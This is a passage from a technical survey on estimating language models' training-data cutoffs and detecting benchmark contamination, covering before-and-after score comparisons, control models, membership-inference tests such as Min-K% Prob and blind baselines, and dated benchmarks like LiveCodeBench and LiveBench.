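A fall in scores can be more informative if the model also produces fewer answers that closely match the published ones. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and compared crashes that developers fixed before and after January 31, 2025. The model's success rate was 6.85% higher on the older crashes, and its rate of producing repairs nearly identical to the developers' was 22.73% higher. Harder new bugs could explain the first gap, but the second looks more like memory, since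 there are often several ways to fix a bug. The two groups also covered similar parts of the kernel, as 38 of the 46 parts with older bugs had newer ones too.

Accuracy often drops sharply after the cutoff on forecasting questions, because training data from before the cutoff can include the outcomes of earlier questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model with enough questions to compare was more accurate on those resolved before its cutoff, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, got 56% of 27 earlier questions right and 40% of 181 later ones.

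### A chart that would hide a sharp fall

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sudden fall, or "cliff", in six models' scores on *InteractBench*, a set of 322 programming problems in which a program must send queries to discover hidden information. For each year, they averaged a model's scores on all the problems released in that year or later. As the starting year advanced, the average changed gradually for every model, with no cliff.

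This way of averaging would make a real, sudden drop in scores look more gradual. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year through 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems every year.

| Starting year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on that year's problems | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Average from that year onward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

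The yearly scores drop by 20 points between 2023 and 2024, while the running average never drops by more than 6.7 points from one year to the next. The smooth curves for the six models are therefore compatible with both clean data and a moderate, sudden drop in the yearly scores. Separate scores for each year, or preferably each quarter, would be more informative if each period had enough problems.

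These comparisons often have too few tasks to detect a small fall in score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from about 50% to 45%, a tester needs roughly 1,600 tasks on each side of the date. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from puzzles that people post online, has only 56 puzzles from May and June 2026 in its evaluation set, so a score near 50% on them is uncertain by about 13 points either way. *Puzzling-Bench* calls the comparison a useful check rather than a decisive test, partly because a change in score could come from either exposure in training or a change in the puzzles' difficulty.

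### When the tasks themselves change

Adding more tasks would not correct for changes in difficulty. If tasks get harder over time, scores fall even without contamination, and if tasks get easier, contamination can go unnoticed. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 points higher for earlier periods than for later ones, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5, but cautions that even this interval does not bound the effect of contamination, because the topics and the number of papers also changed.

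The mix of tasks can change after the date even if each kind of task stays equally hard. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a scale from 0 to 7, using 145 problems from six mathematics competitions between 2022 and 2025. All three models had lower mean and median scores on problems from after their cutoffs. The researchers say this may reflect contamination or difficulty with unfamiliar problems.

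The difference may also reflect which competitions are on each side of the cutoff. The models did best on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, with an average of 3.09. They did worst on the tests that select the US olympiad team, with an average of 1.26. The Putnam supplied 36 of the 116 problems from 2022 to 2024 and none of the 29 from 2025, while the share of team selection problems rose from 10% to 21%. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so for that model the change in mix alone would lower the later average. Comparing scores within each competition would remove this effect.

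On the professional knowledge questions in *ORQA* (2026), scores rose after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on questions whose sources predate its cutoff and 72.6% on later ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 59.6% to 76.5%. *ORQA* considers contamination unlikely because scores do not consistently fall after the cutoff. But rises of 17 to 22 percentage points suggest that the later questions were much easier, which could hide a contamination benefit of several points on the earlier ones.

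Grouping tasks by difficulty is one way to correct for drift. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) did this with 40 tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. The agent based on o4-mini scored lower on easy tasks from after the cutoff than on those from before it (42.1 versus 64.6), but higher on medium tasks (33.7 versus 28.7) and hard ones (20.1 versus 12.2). The agent based on GPT-5 showed no consistent advantage on older tasks either. With so few tasks in each group, only a very large effect would be noticeable.

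Scores can also decline before the cutoff because recent material has had less time to spread. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for particular versions of software libraries. Scores fell toward the newest versions for functions that change between versions, but stayed flat for functions that do not. The decline appeared even in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every version in the test. For models with cutoffs inside the tested period, the score fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. A tester who took the first decline as the cutoff would place it too early for those models.

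### Using a control that has not seen the data

A model that cannot have seen the tasks from either period can serve as a control. If its score stays level while another model's score falls on the later tasks, the fall is unlikely to be due to the later tasks being harder.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, used such controls for TimesX, a forecasting test. They had two language models forecast 120 series of Google search activity, and split the results at June 2024, which they give as both models' training cutoff. The controls were TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0, models built only to forecast series of numbers. According to their developers' descriptions, neither was trained on the series from either period. The table gives the error relative to a simple baseline forecast, so lower is better.

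| Model | Type | Error before June 2024 | Error after June 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | About 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | About 12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Control | 0.563 | 0.573 | About 2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Control | 0.691 | 0.696 | About 1% |

The controls' errors hardly changed, so the later series were not much harder to forecast from numbers alone. The language models probably did better on the earlier period because they had seen the series or read about the events behind them. Gemini forecast better than TimesFM before June 2024 and worse afterward, so a test on only the earlier months would have wrongly ranked Gemini higher.

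Because the controls are a different type of model, they would not show the effect of a change that matters only to language models, such as a change in how useful their general knowledge was for the later topics. The cutoff for Gemini 2.0 Flash is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues use June 2024, while Zhang and colleagues use August 2024. If August is correct, the later group includes two months of data that the model may have seen in training, and the true increase in error may be larger than 15%.

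Comparing a model's scores across programming languages can sometimes help show whether a drop after its cutoff comes from memorization or harder tasks. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks in four languages. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. Its Scala score dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its OCaml and Haskell scores stayed about level. The researchers attribute this difference to training data that contain little OCaml or Haskell, which left the model few solutions to memorize. If the later tasks were harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, but the OCaml and Haskell scores started low and had less room to fall.

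### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most tasks have no specialized control, but a second language model with a different cutoff can be used instead. Suppose a tester gives two models the same questions, some published in 2024 and some in 2025. Model A's training data end in December 2024 and Model B's in December 2023. The scores are invented.

| Model | Questions from 2024 | Questions from 2025 | Change |
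|---|---|---|---|
| A (data end in December 2024) | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| B (data end in December 2023) | 55% | 52% | −3 points |

Model B saw neither set, so its 3-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the 2025 questions are. If they are also that much harder for Model A, the remaining 17 points of Model A's drop most likely come from its exposure to the 2024 questions.

The method also works when Model A's cutoff is unknown. Model A leads by 15 points on the 2024 questions and trails by 2 on the 2025 questions. The tester can calculate this gap for each month to see when A's advantage disappears. Changes in difficulty that affect both models cancel out.

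Model B could also be a model with a later cutoff than A's, but it would be a weaker control because it may have seen both sets of tasks. Any drop in its score would then reflect both difficulty and the effect LibEvoBench found, in which models are less familiar with newer material even when it predates their cutoff.

The two models should be about equally able. Suppose Model B were so strong that its score fell from 97% to 94%, also a fall of 3 points. Its odds of a right answer would drop from about 32 to 16, or by half. Model A's odds drop from 2.3 to 1, or by slightly more than half. In terms of odds, the 2025 questions are almost as much harder for B as for A, so contamination would explain little of the difference between their score drops.

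Well-matched pairs of models are hard to find because newer models tend to be more capable and more exposed. Xiao and Cheng tried to estimate the effect of exposure by comparing models released before and after each test came out. In a collection of 12 models, 9 of the 11 tests had no model that was released before them. In a larger collection of 69, only a few weak models were released before the tests, and on a set of school mathematics problems the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how the questions were averaged. The estimate became stable only when they chose a test from the middle of the period, so that the models released before and after it overlapped in ability.

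Using several reference models makes the comparison depend less on any one pair. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's score on a suspect test with its score on a reference test, and uses other models' scores on both to estimate how much the tests differ in difficulty. It then checks whether the model does significantly better on the suspect test than that difference would predict.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applied the two-model comparison to forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024. The researchers put DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff after these questions, at January 2025, and GPT-5.1's before them, at September 2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

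On the same 2024 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. The two models scored about the same on questions from after their own cutoffs, with 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.21 for GPT-5.1, so a general advantage in forecasting would not explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions. The researchers conclude that the lead comes from leaked outcomes.

The same scores could help to estimate the training cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek does not disclose. Qian and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of financial facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, but its lead on these forecasts suggests that its training data extend into the fourth. However, the researchers assumed the January 2025 cutoff to show that outcomes had leaked. To infer the cutoff from the leak instead, a tester needs other evidence that the model knew the outcomes,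 such as correct answers to direct questions about events from those months.

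## Testing whether particular dated documents were in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, whereas comparing scores on older and newer tasks gives evidence about whole groups of texts. A reliable test would be very useful for dating closed models, because a single confirmed article would set a lower bound on the data end date, even if the model could not answer any questions about the month the article appeared.

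Researchers found that many tests of whether a document was in a model's training data were mostly distinguishing old texts from new ones, which is possible without consulting a model. Earlier results had made the tests look good enough to use on particular dated documents.

### How researchers score a membership test

A text is called a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member if it was not. A membership test gives each text a score and classifies every text above some threshold as a member. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test classifies as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it classifies as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

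AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a test separates members from non-members across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Suppose three members score 9, 7 and 4, and three non-members score 6, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 5, the true positive rate is 2/3 and the false positive rate is 1/3. The member outscores the non-member in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

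The false positive rate matters most when estimating a cutoff. If the test wrongly classified a single text from June as training data, the estimated cutoff would move to June.

### Min-K% Prob and the WikiMIA test set

Perplexity alone is a weak membership test, because a simple text has low perplexity whether or not the model has seen it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that surprise the model most. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their method, Min-K% Prob, has four steps:

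1. Run the model over the text and record the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The researchers tried values from 10 to 50 and settled on 20.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. Call the text a member if the average is above a threshold.

If E is the number of tokens kept, the score is

Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log P(token | all tokens before it), summed over the kept tokens.

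Suppose a model gives every token of a ten-token text a probability of 1/4. In a second ten-token text, it gives eight tokens a probability of 1/2 and two a probability of 1/64. Both texts have a perplexity of 4, so perplexity can't distinguish them. With k = 20, the method keeps only the two least likely tokens from each text, and the scores are −1.39 for the first and −4.16 for the second. The first text's higher score means it is more likely to have been in the training data.

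To measure how well this worked, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a test set of 394 Wikipedia event articles from before 2017 (the members) and 394 created after the start of 2023 (the non-members). A model trained on Wikipedia and released between those dates probably had the old articles in its training data and cannot have had the new ones. On five such models, Min-K% Prob had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

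The researchers also tested GPT-3 on book excerpts. The AUROC was 0.88 for separating 50 books that ChatGPT had memorized from 50 first published in 2023. Using the threshold from that comparison, they estimated that for nearly 90 of 100 other copyrighted books, more than half of the excerpts had been in GPT-3's training data.

### Dates in the text give the answer away

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate WikiMIA's members from its non-members without using the model. Their simplest method finds the latest date mentioned in a text and classifies the text as a member if that date is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it correctly identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test, Min-K%++. A "bag of words" classifier, based only on which words a text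 contains, identified 94.7%.

These blind baselines use no information about any model's training data, so they succeed only because the two groups of texts differ. A membership test that does no better may be detecting the same differences. Das and colleagues found blind baselines that beat the best published result on each of the eight evaluation sets they examined, including the set of books.

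Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of the field. A bag-of-words classifier beat chance on all six test sets they examined, which researchers had assembled after the models' release. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on abstracts of scientific papers to 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023".

Controlling for one difference between members and non-members often leaves others. In one of the six sets, both groups were old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, chosen to have similar original publication dates. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. Cutting the first and last 10% of each book only lowered the AUROC to 0.89.

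### Near-chance results on random splits

A fair comparison needs documents that differ only in whether the model trained on them. The Pile allows this because its creators set part of it aside for testing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five membership inference methods on Pythia models using this split. No method reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, Min-K% Prob scored 0.521 with the largest model, and the best of the five methods scored 0.558.

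Duan and colleagues found that these tests perform poorly partly because developers usually train a model on most of its pretraining data only about once, which leaves a faint trace of any one document. On models trained repeatedly on the same data, the tests did better as the number of passes increased.

The other reason is that texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in a GitHub non-member. The line between members and non-members is therefore blurred. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a non-member may share much of its wording with the training data, while a lightly edited member no longer matches the original.

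Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can again make it possible to tell members from non-members by their text alone. Duan and colleagues released a test collection called MIMIR. One version excludes non-members that share more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, which leaves an unusual set of non-members. Meeus and colleagues tested a blind classifier, which sees the texts but not the model's outputs. It was close to chance on the unfiltered split but reached an AUROC of 0.73 on the filtered arXiv papers and 0.86 on the filtered GitHub code.

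### Why the flaw is worst for dating

To test whether a model trained on a particular novel, a tester can look for comparable novels from the same years that the model did not see. Such a comparison is harder to make when estimating a training cutoff, because the documents in the training data predate the cutoff and most of the other documents were written after it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a document's age from the effect of training on it.

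Duan and colleagues showed that a difference in age alone can make membership tests look more accurate. They compared one set of members, papers from before July 2020, with non-members from progressively later periods. The tests separated the two groups more easily as the gap in time grew, even though none of the non-members were in the training data.

Shorter gaps reduce the problem but do not remove it. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Those from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from the template of a conference with a deadline that month. At a false positive rate of 1%, a blind baseline based on a few rare words identified 2.7% of the February papers, and the best membership test identified 2.5%.

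Suppose a test's average score falls by 1 point each month because newer texts mention newer people and products, and by an extra 0.5 points in the first month after the training data ends. The monthly falls might then be 1, 1, 1.5, 1 and 1. A tester could easily miss the 1.5-point fall that marks the cutoff, especially since real monthly falls would vary by chance. The newest documents in the training data also tend to have the fewest copies there, so the signal is weakest for the months just before the cutoff.

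### Fairer comparisons

The most reliable remedy is to write many similar texts, plant a random selection of them in the training data and keep the rest as non-members. Meeus and colleagues used texts that earlier researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing 500 planted texts from 500 others.

| Copies of each planted text | Min-K% Prob | Comparison with a reference model |
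|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The test in the last column compares the model's prediction error with that of Llama 2. A blind classifier scored 0.54 on these texts, so neither test detected them at ten copies. The texts were deliberately odd, which makes them easier to detect than ordinary documents.

If nobody planted texts in advance, a tester can use regression discontinuity, a method from economics. To estimate the effect of a welfare program, economists compare people just below its income limit with people just above it, because the two groups are otherwise much alike. Meeus and colleagues applied the idea to OpenLLaMA, an open model with public training data, by comparing arXiv papers from the month before its cutoff with papers from the month after. The blind classifier's AUROC fell to 0.534, so most of the difference in age was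 gone. The membership tests also stayed close to chance.

That experiment started from a known cutoff. A tester who did not know the cutoff would have to compare every pair of neighboring months to find one with an unusual difference. The tests barely detected such a difference even at the right boundary.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines scores from a large collection of texts into one statistical test of whether the model trained on that collection. A difference too small to identify any one document can become clear across thousands. But the tester needs a second collection that the model did not train on and that otherwise resembles the first. If the second collection is newer, combining scores also makes the effect of age clearer, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but not bias.

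### Comparing a model's continuations with the real text

Unlike most of these tests, the N-gram Coverage Attack needs only generated text, so it works on closed models. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, describe it as follows:

1. Give the model the first half of a document and ask it to continue, usually 50 times.
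2. Compare each continuation with the real second half. One measure, coverage, is the share of the real words that lie in a run of at least L words that also appears in the continuation.
3. Combine the results, for example by taking the highest, and call the document a member if the result is above a threshold.

Suppose the real second half has 20 words, and a continuation shares with it one run of six words and another of two. With L = 3, only the six-word run counts, so the coverage is 6/20, or 30%.

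Hallinan and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA whose non-members date from after March 1, 2024. They also built a harder set that compares two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later, so the topics are the same in both. The table gives the AUROC for coverage.

| Model | WikiMIA-24 | Old and new versions of the same summaries |
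|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For GPT-4o, most of the apparent success disappears when the topics match. Some of the drop may occur because two versions of a summary can share much of their wording, which makes them harder to tell apart. GPT-3.5 Instruct and LLaMA 65B kept their scores, perhaps because they had learned the older versions better, as Cheng and colleagues found when they compared dated versions of Wikipedia pages. The topic-matched set still compares old text with new, so it doesn't fully separate membership in the training data from age.

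### The O'Reilly books and GPT-4o

A multiple-choice test called DE-COP also works without a document's token probabilities. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used it to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher:

1. They split 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each.
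2. They asked a model which of the four passages was the original, using all 24 possible orders of the answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.
3. They averaged the results for each book.
4. They calculated how well these averages separated books from before the model's cutoff from books published after it.

The table gives the AUROC for books, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Paywalled text | Freely available text |
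|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) |

The intervals are wide because the study has few books. For GPT-4o, the researchers' list leaves 19 books from 2020 to 2022 and only five from 2024. An AUROC of 0.82 means the older book had the higher average in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs.

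GPT-4o Mini is the control for age because it has the same reported cutoff as GPT-4o. If changes in language explained GPT-4o's result, the smaller model should show a similar one. The check is sensible, but the two models' intervals overlap heavily. GPT-4o Mini is also worse at recognizing human writing in general. On books from after the cutoff, it chose the original 57% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. A small model could miss both the memorized passages and the changes in language.

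The result is moderate evidence that GPT-4o had seen paywalled text from some of the older books. It does not help date the model, because Rosenblat and colleagues left out every book from 2023, the year of the model's cutoff. The test may also become less useful as models improve. They estimate that once a model recognizes more than 96% of unseen originals, the test could no longer detect a difference between seen and unseen paragraphs.

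### Results for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) calls the problem of testing closed models that return only text "underexplored". Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, report some of the highest scores so far. Their method, SimMIA, asks the model to predict the next word at every point in a text, repeating each request ten times for closed models, and measures how close the predictions are to the real word. It then repeats the process with several texts known to be absent from the training data placed in front of the text being tested. If the predictions get much worse, the method treats the tested text as likely to have been in the training data.

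Yi and Li built a new test set, WikiMIA-25, and used 120 members and 120 non-members from it. For each model, the table shows the better result from two versions of the method.

| Model | AUROC | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.902 | 71.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774 | 32.7% |

The members are Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members are events from March to September 2025. As in WikiMIA, the two groups differ in date, here by a wider gap, and the main results include no blind baseline. The method could even strengthen the effect of age, because the texts it places before the tested text are also from 2025. They may lead the model to expect recent news and to predict a text from 2015 less well, whether or not it was in the training data.

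Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, so the data may include documents from up to five of the seven months labelled "non-members". A high score on these labels is therefore poor evidence that the test detects membership.

Yi and Li also tested their method on the filtered version of MIMIR, which Meeus and colleagues had used to test a blind classifier. The next table compares the AUROC of the method and the classifier.

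| Source | Blind classifier | SimMIA on Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| arXiv | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| PubMed Central | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GitHub | 0.86 | 0.84 |

SimMIA clearly outperforms a classifier that never queries the model on Wikipedia and mathematics, so it may detect some real membership in the training data. On the other four sources, it does about as well as that classifier, or worse.

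Tests on images have the same weakness. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-4 and Claude 3 with photographs and uses images collected after January 2024 as non-members. Better test sets are emerging, such as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark designed to control for confounding differences.

### CoDeC and annual benchmarks

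CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) tests whole datasets instead of single documents. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that an example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material. If the model already knows a dataset, another item from it adds little and may disturb what the model has memorized. The method works like this:

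1. Measure the average log probability of the tokens in one item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front and measure again.
3. Repeat for every item. The score is the percentage of items that the model predicts worse with the extra text.

The CoDeC paper treats scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. But the unseen datasets were newer, and some were a very different kind of data, such as a computer's system log.

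Their fine-tuning experiments are more convincing because the texts stay the same and only the model's exposure to them changes. After the researchers trained four models on a chosen dataset, the dataset's score always rose above 90%. For Qwen 2.5, the method scored the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 100% and the test questions at 27%. Alibaba had deliberately included the training questions and removed those that overlapped heavily with the test.

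Zawalski and colleagues then applied CoDeC to problems from annual mathematics competitions. They compared scores for problems from before and after each model's assumed cutoff. For all six open-weight models, the median score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for the later problems.

In this comparison, the researchers counted 2023 as after the cutoff for two Llama models and 2024 as after the cutoff for Gemma 3 4B, but the developers give cutoffs of December 2023 and August 2024. Some of the problems counted as post-cutoff may therefore have been in the training data. That would tend to make the measured drop smaller than the true one, and it means the test did not locate the cutoff. Changes in the problems over the years could also explain part of the drop.

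Yearly datasets can also fail to reveal a cutoff because CoDeC responds to related material. A model trained on decades of competition problems may score high on the next year's problems without having trained on them, because their style is similar. CoDeC requires token probabilities too, which rules out most closed models. It also fails on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which scores above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning disrupts its prediction of ordinary text.

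### A month-by-month procedure

The available evidence suggests that a tester who wants to date a model this way should prepare before the developer collects the data:

1. Each month, write a large number of similar texts. Publish a random half of them, preferably on many websites, and keep the other half private.
2. Check that a blind classifier cannot tell the two halves apart.
3. Try the scoring method on an open model with known training data, then fix the settings.
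4. When a new model appears, turn off search and score both halves for each month.
5. Include some months from after the model's release, where any difference is a false alarm.
6. Take the last month with a clear difference as a lower bound on the data end date.

Because both halves come from the same month, age can't explain a difference between them. The private texts can be used for only one round, since sending them to a provider could put them in a later model's training data. As with event probing, finding no difference for a given month does not show that the training data had ended by then.

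If nobody prepared such texts, the tester has to use ordinary documents and compare the model with one that has a known, earlier cutoff, as with older and newer tasks. This design is weaker because the two models may respond differently to changes in language.

The number of texts depends on how well the test separates members from non-members. If the scores in both halves follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of A corresponds to a gap between the averages of

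d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the tester examines 12 months, accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm across all of them, and wants an 80% chance of detecting each month that is in the data. The false positive rate for each month must then be about 0.4%, and each half needs

n = 2 × (2.64 + 0.84)² / d²

texts. The table applies this formula to four levels of accuracy from the studies above.

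| AUROC for single texts | Where a similar figure occurred | Texts in each half, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Min-K% Prob on the Pile | About 4,800 |
| 0.55 | N-gram coverage, GPT-4o, matched summaries | About 770 |
| 0.60 | Upper limit for most sources in the Pile | About 190 |
| 0.70 | Planted texts with 1,000 copies each | About 45 |

At an AUROC of 0.55 and 50 continuations per text, the tester would need about 77,000 continuations for each month. These figures apply only if every published text reached the training data. If only half did, the gap between the averages would halve, and the tester would need about four times as many texts.

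Proving that one particular document was in the data requires a far lower error rate. A tester who checks 1,000 documents from each of 12 months makes 12,000 decisions. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 240,000. The studies above report results at false positive rates of 1% or 5%, and WikiMIA's 394 non-members are too few to measure a much lower rate. To show with 95% confidence that a test achieves 1 in 240,000, a tester would have to run it on about 720,000 known non-members without a single false alarm.

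## Using dated tasks to support claims about ability

Nobody can reliably show that a closed model has never seen a particular test question, so evaluators mostly rely on dates. They test the model on tasks that did not exist when its training data ended. In a time-stamped task set, every task has a publication date, so evaluators can discard those published before the model's training cutoff and report the score on the rest. A release-date split instead keeps the older tasks for comparison.

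### How LiveCodeBench drops old problems

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, did this for programming:

1. They collected problems from regular contests on three websites (LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces) and gave each problem the date of its contest.
2. For each model, they looked up the reported cutoff. If the developer gave none, they used the release date.
3. They kept only the problems from after that date.
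4. They had the model write ten programs for each problem. The score is the share of programs that pass every test.

Contest dates are unusually reliable because organizers keep the problems secret until the contest starts. Scientific findings are harder to date. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on biology papers that appeared after the models' release. It dates each paper by the day PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, added it, because this is closer to when the paper became public than the official publication date. A preprint could still have made the finding public months earlier. For RE-SEARCH, the game in which models rediscover the ideas of recent papers, Gao and colleagues dated each paper by its first appearance on either arXiv or the conference's site.

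Dropping old problems from LiveCodeBench changed some models' scores substantially. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released the model. On AtCoder problems, the models' scores hardly changed over the same months. An evaluator who used only AtCoder could have kept the old problems with little effect on the results, but could not have known that in advance.

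To compare models fairly, an evaluator has to give them the same problems, so the latest training cutoff among the models determines how many problems can be used. Jain and colleagues used only problems from September 2023 onward for every model because of DeepSeek, and this reduced the set from 511 problems to 349. They estimate that the reduction adds 1% to 1.5% of noise to the scores. That estimate is probably too low, because they obtained it by drawing sets of 349 from the same 511 problems, which leaves out the variation that problems from new contests would add.

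If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

LiveCodeBench grew by about 39 problems a month in its first year. The table shows the margin of error around a score of 60% on problems collected at that rate over different lengths of time, with one attempt per problem.

| Months of new problems | Problems left | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 511 | ±4 points |
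| 9 | 349 | ±5 points |
| 4 | About 160 | ±8 points |
| 2 | About 80 | ±11 points |
| 1 | About 40 | ±15 points |

Newer models often fall in the lower rows. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so someone testing it on September 1 would have had two months of problems from after the cutoff. The models people most want to compare therefore have the least usable evidence. Jain and colleagues planned to add problems from other contest sites and to write a private set.

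### How LiveBench replaces questions for every model

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces questions instead of filtering them out, so its test set doesn't shrink. The test had 1,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many came from recent sources, such as news articles, mathematics competitions and abstracts of scientific papers. The plan was to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, which would renew the whole set in roughly six months. The newest questions stay private for a month.

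All models get the same questions, whatever their cutoffs. Even if every monthly batch arrived on time and contained only new material, a model whose training data ended three months before the test could have seen about half the questions. The real share may be higher, because some mathematics questions came from competitions up to 11 months old. The updates have also been slower than planned. The paper includes results for models from November 2024, five months after the test's launch, but describes only two completed updates, the second of which replaced 132 questions. White and colleagues call their test "contamination-limited", which is more accurate than the "contamination free" in LiveCodeBench's title.

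LiveBench's maintainers choose which tasks to replace by age and by how easy the tasks have become. This keeps the test hard enough to separate strong models, but it makes scores from different dates hard to compare. After the two updates, average scores were about 1.2% lower, while the ranking of the models had hardly changed. LiveBench is therefore better suited to ranking models tested at the same time than to measuring progress over the years. The benchmark has since grown. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art results, collected scores for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets in seven categories.

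### When the developer gives no cutoff

LiveCodeBench's fallback, the release date, is the safest choice, but it can exclude usable problems. Claude Fable 5 came out more than four months after the end of its training data. At LiveCodeBench's early rate of collecting problems, an evaluator who knew only the release date would have excluded about 170 of them unnecessarily.

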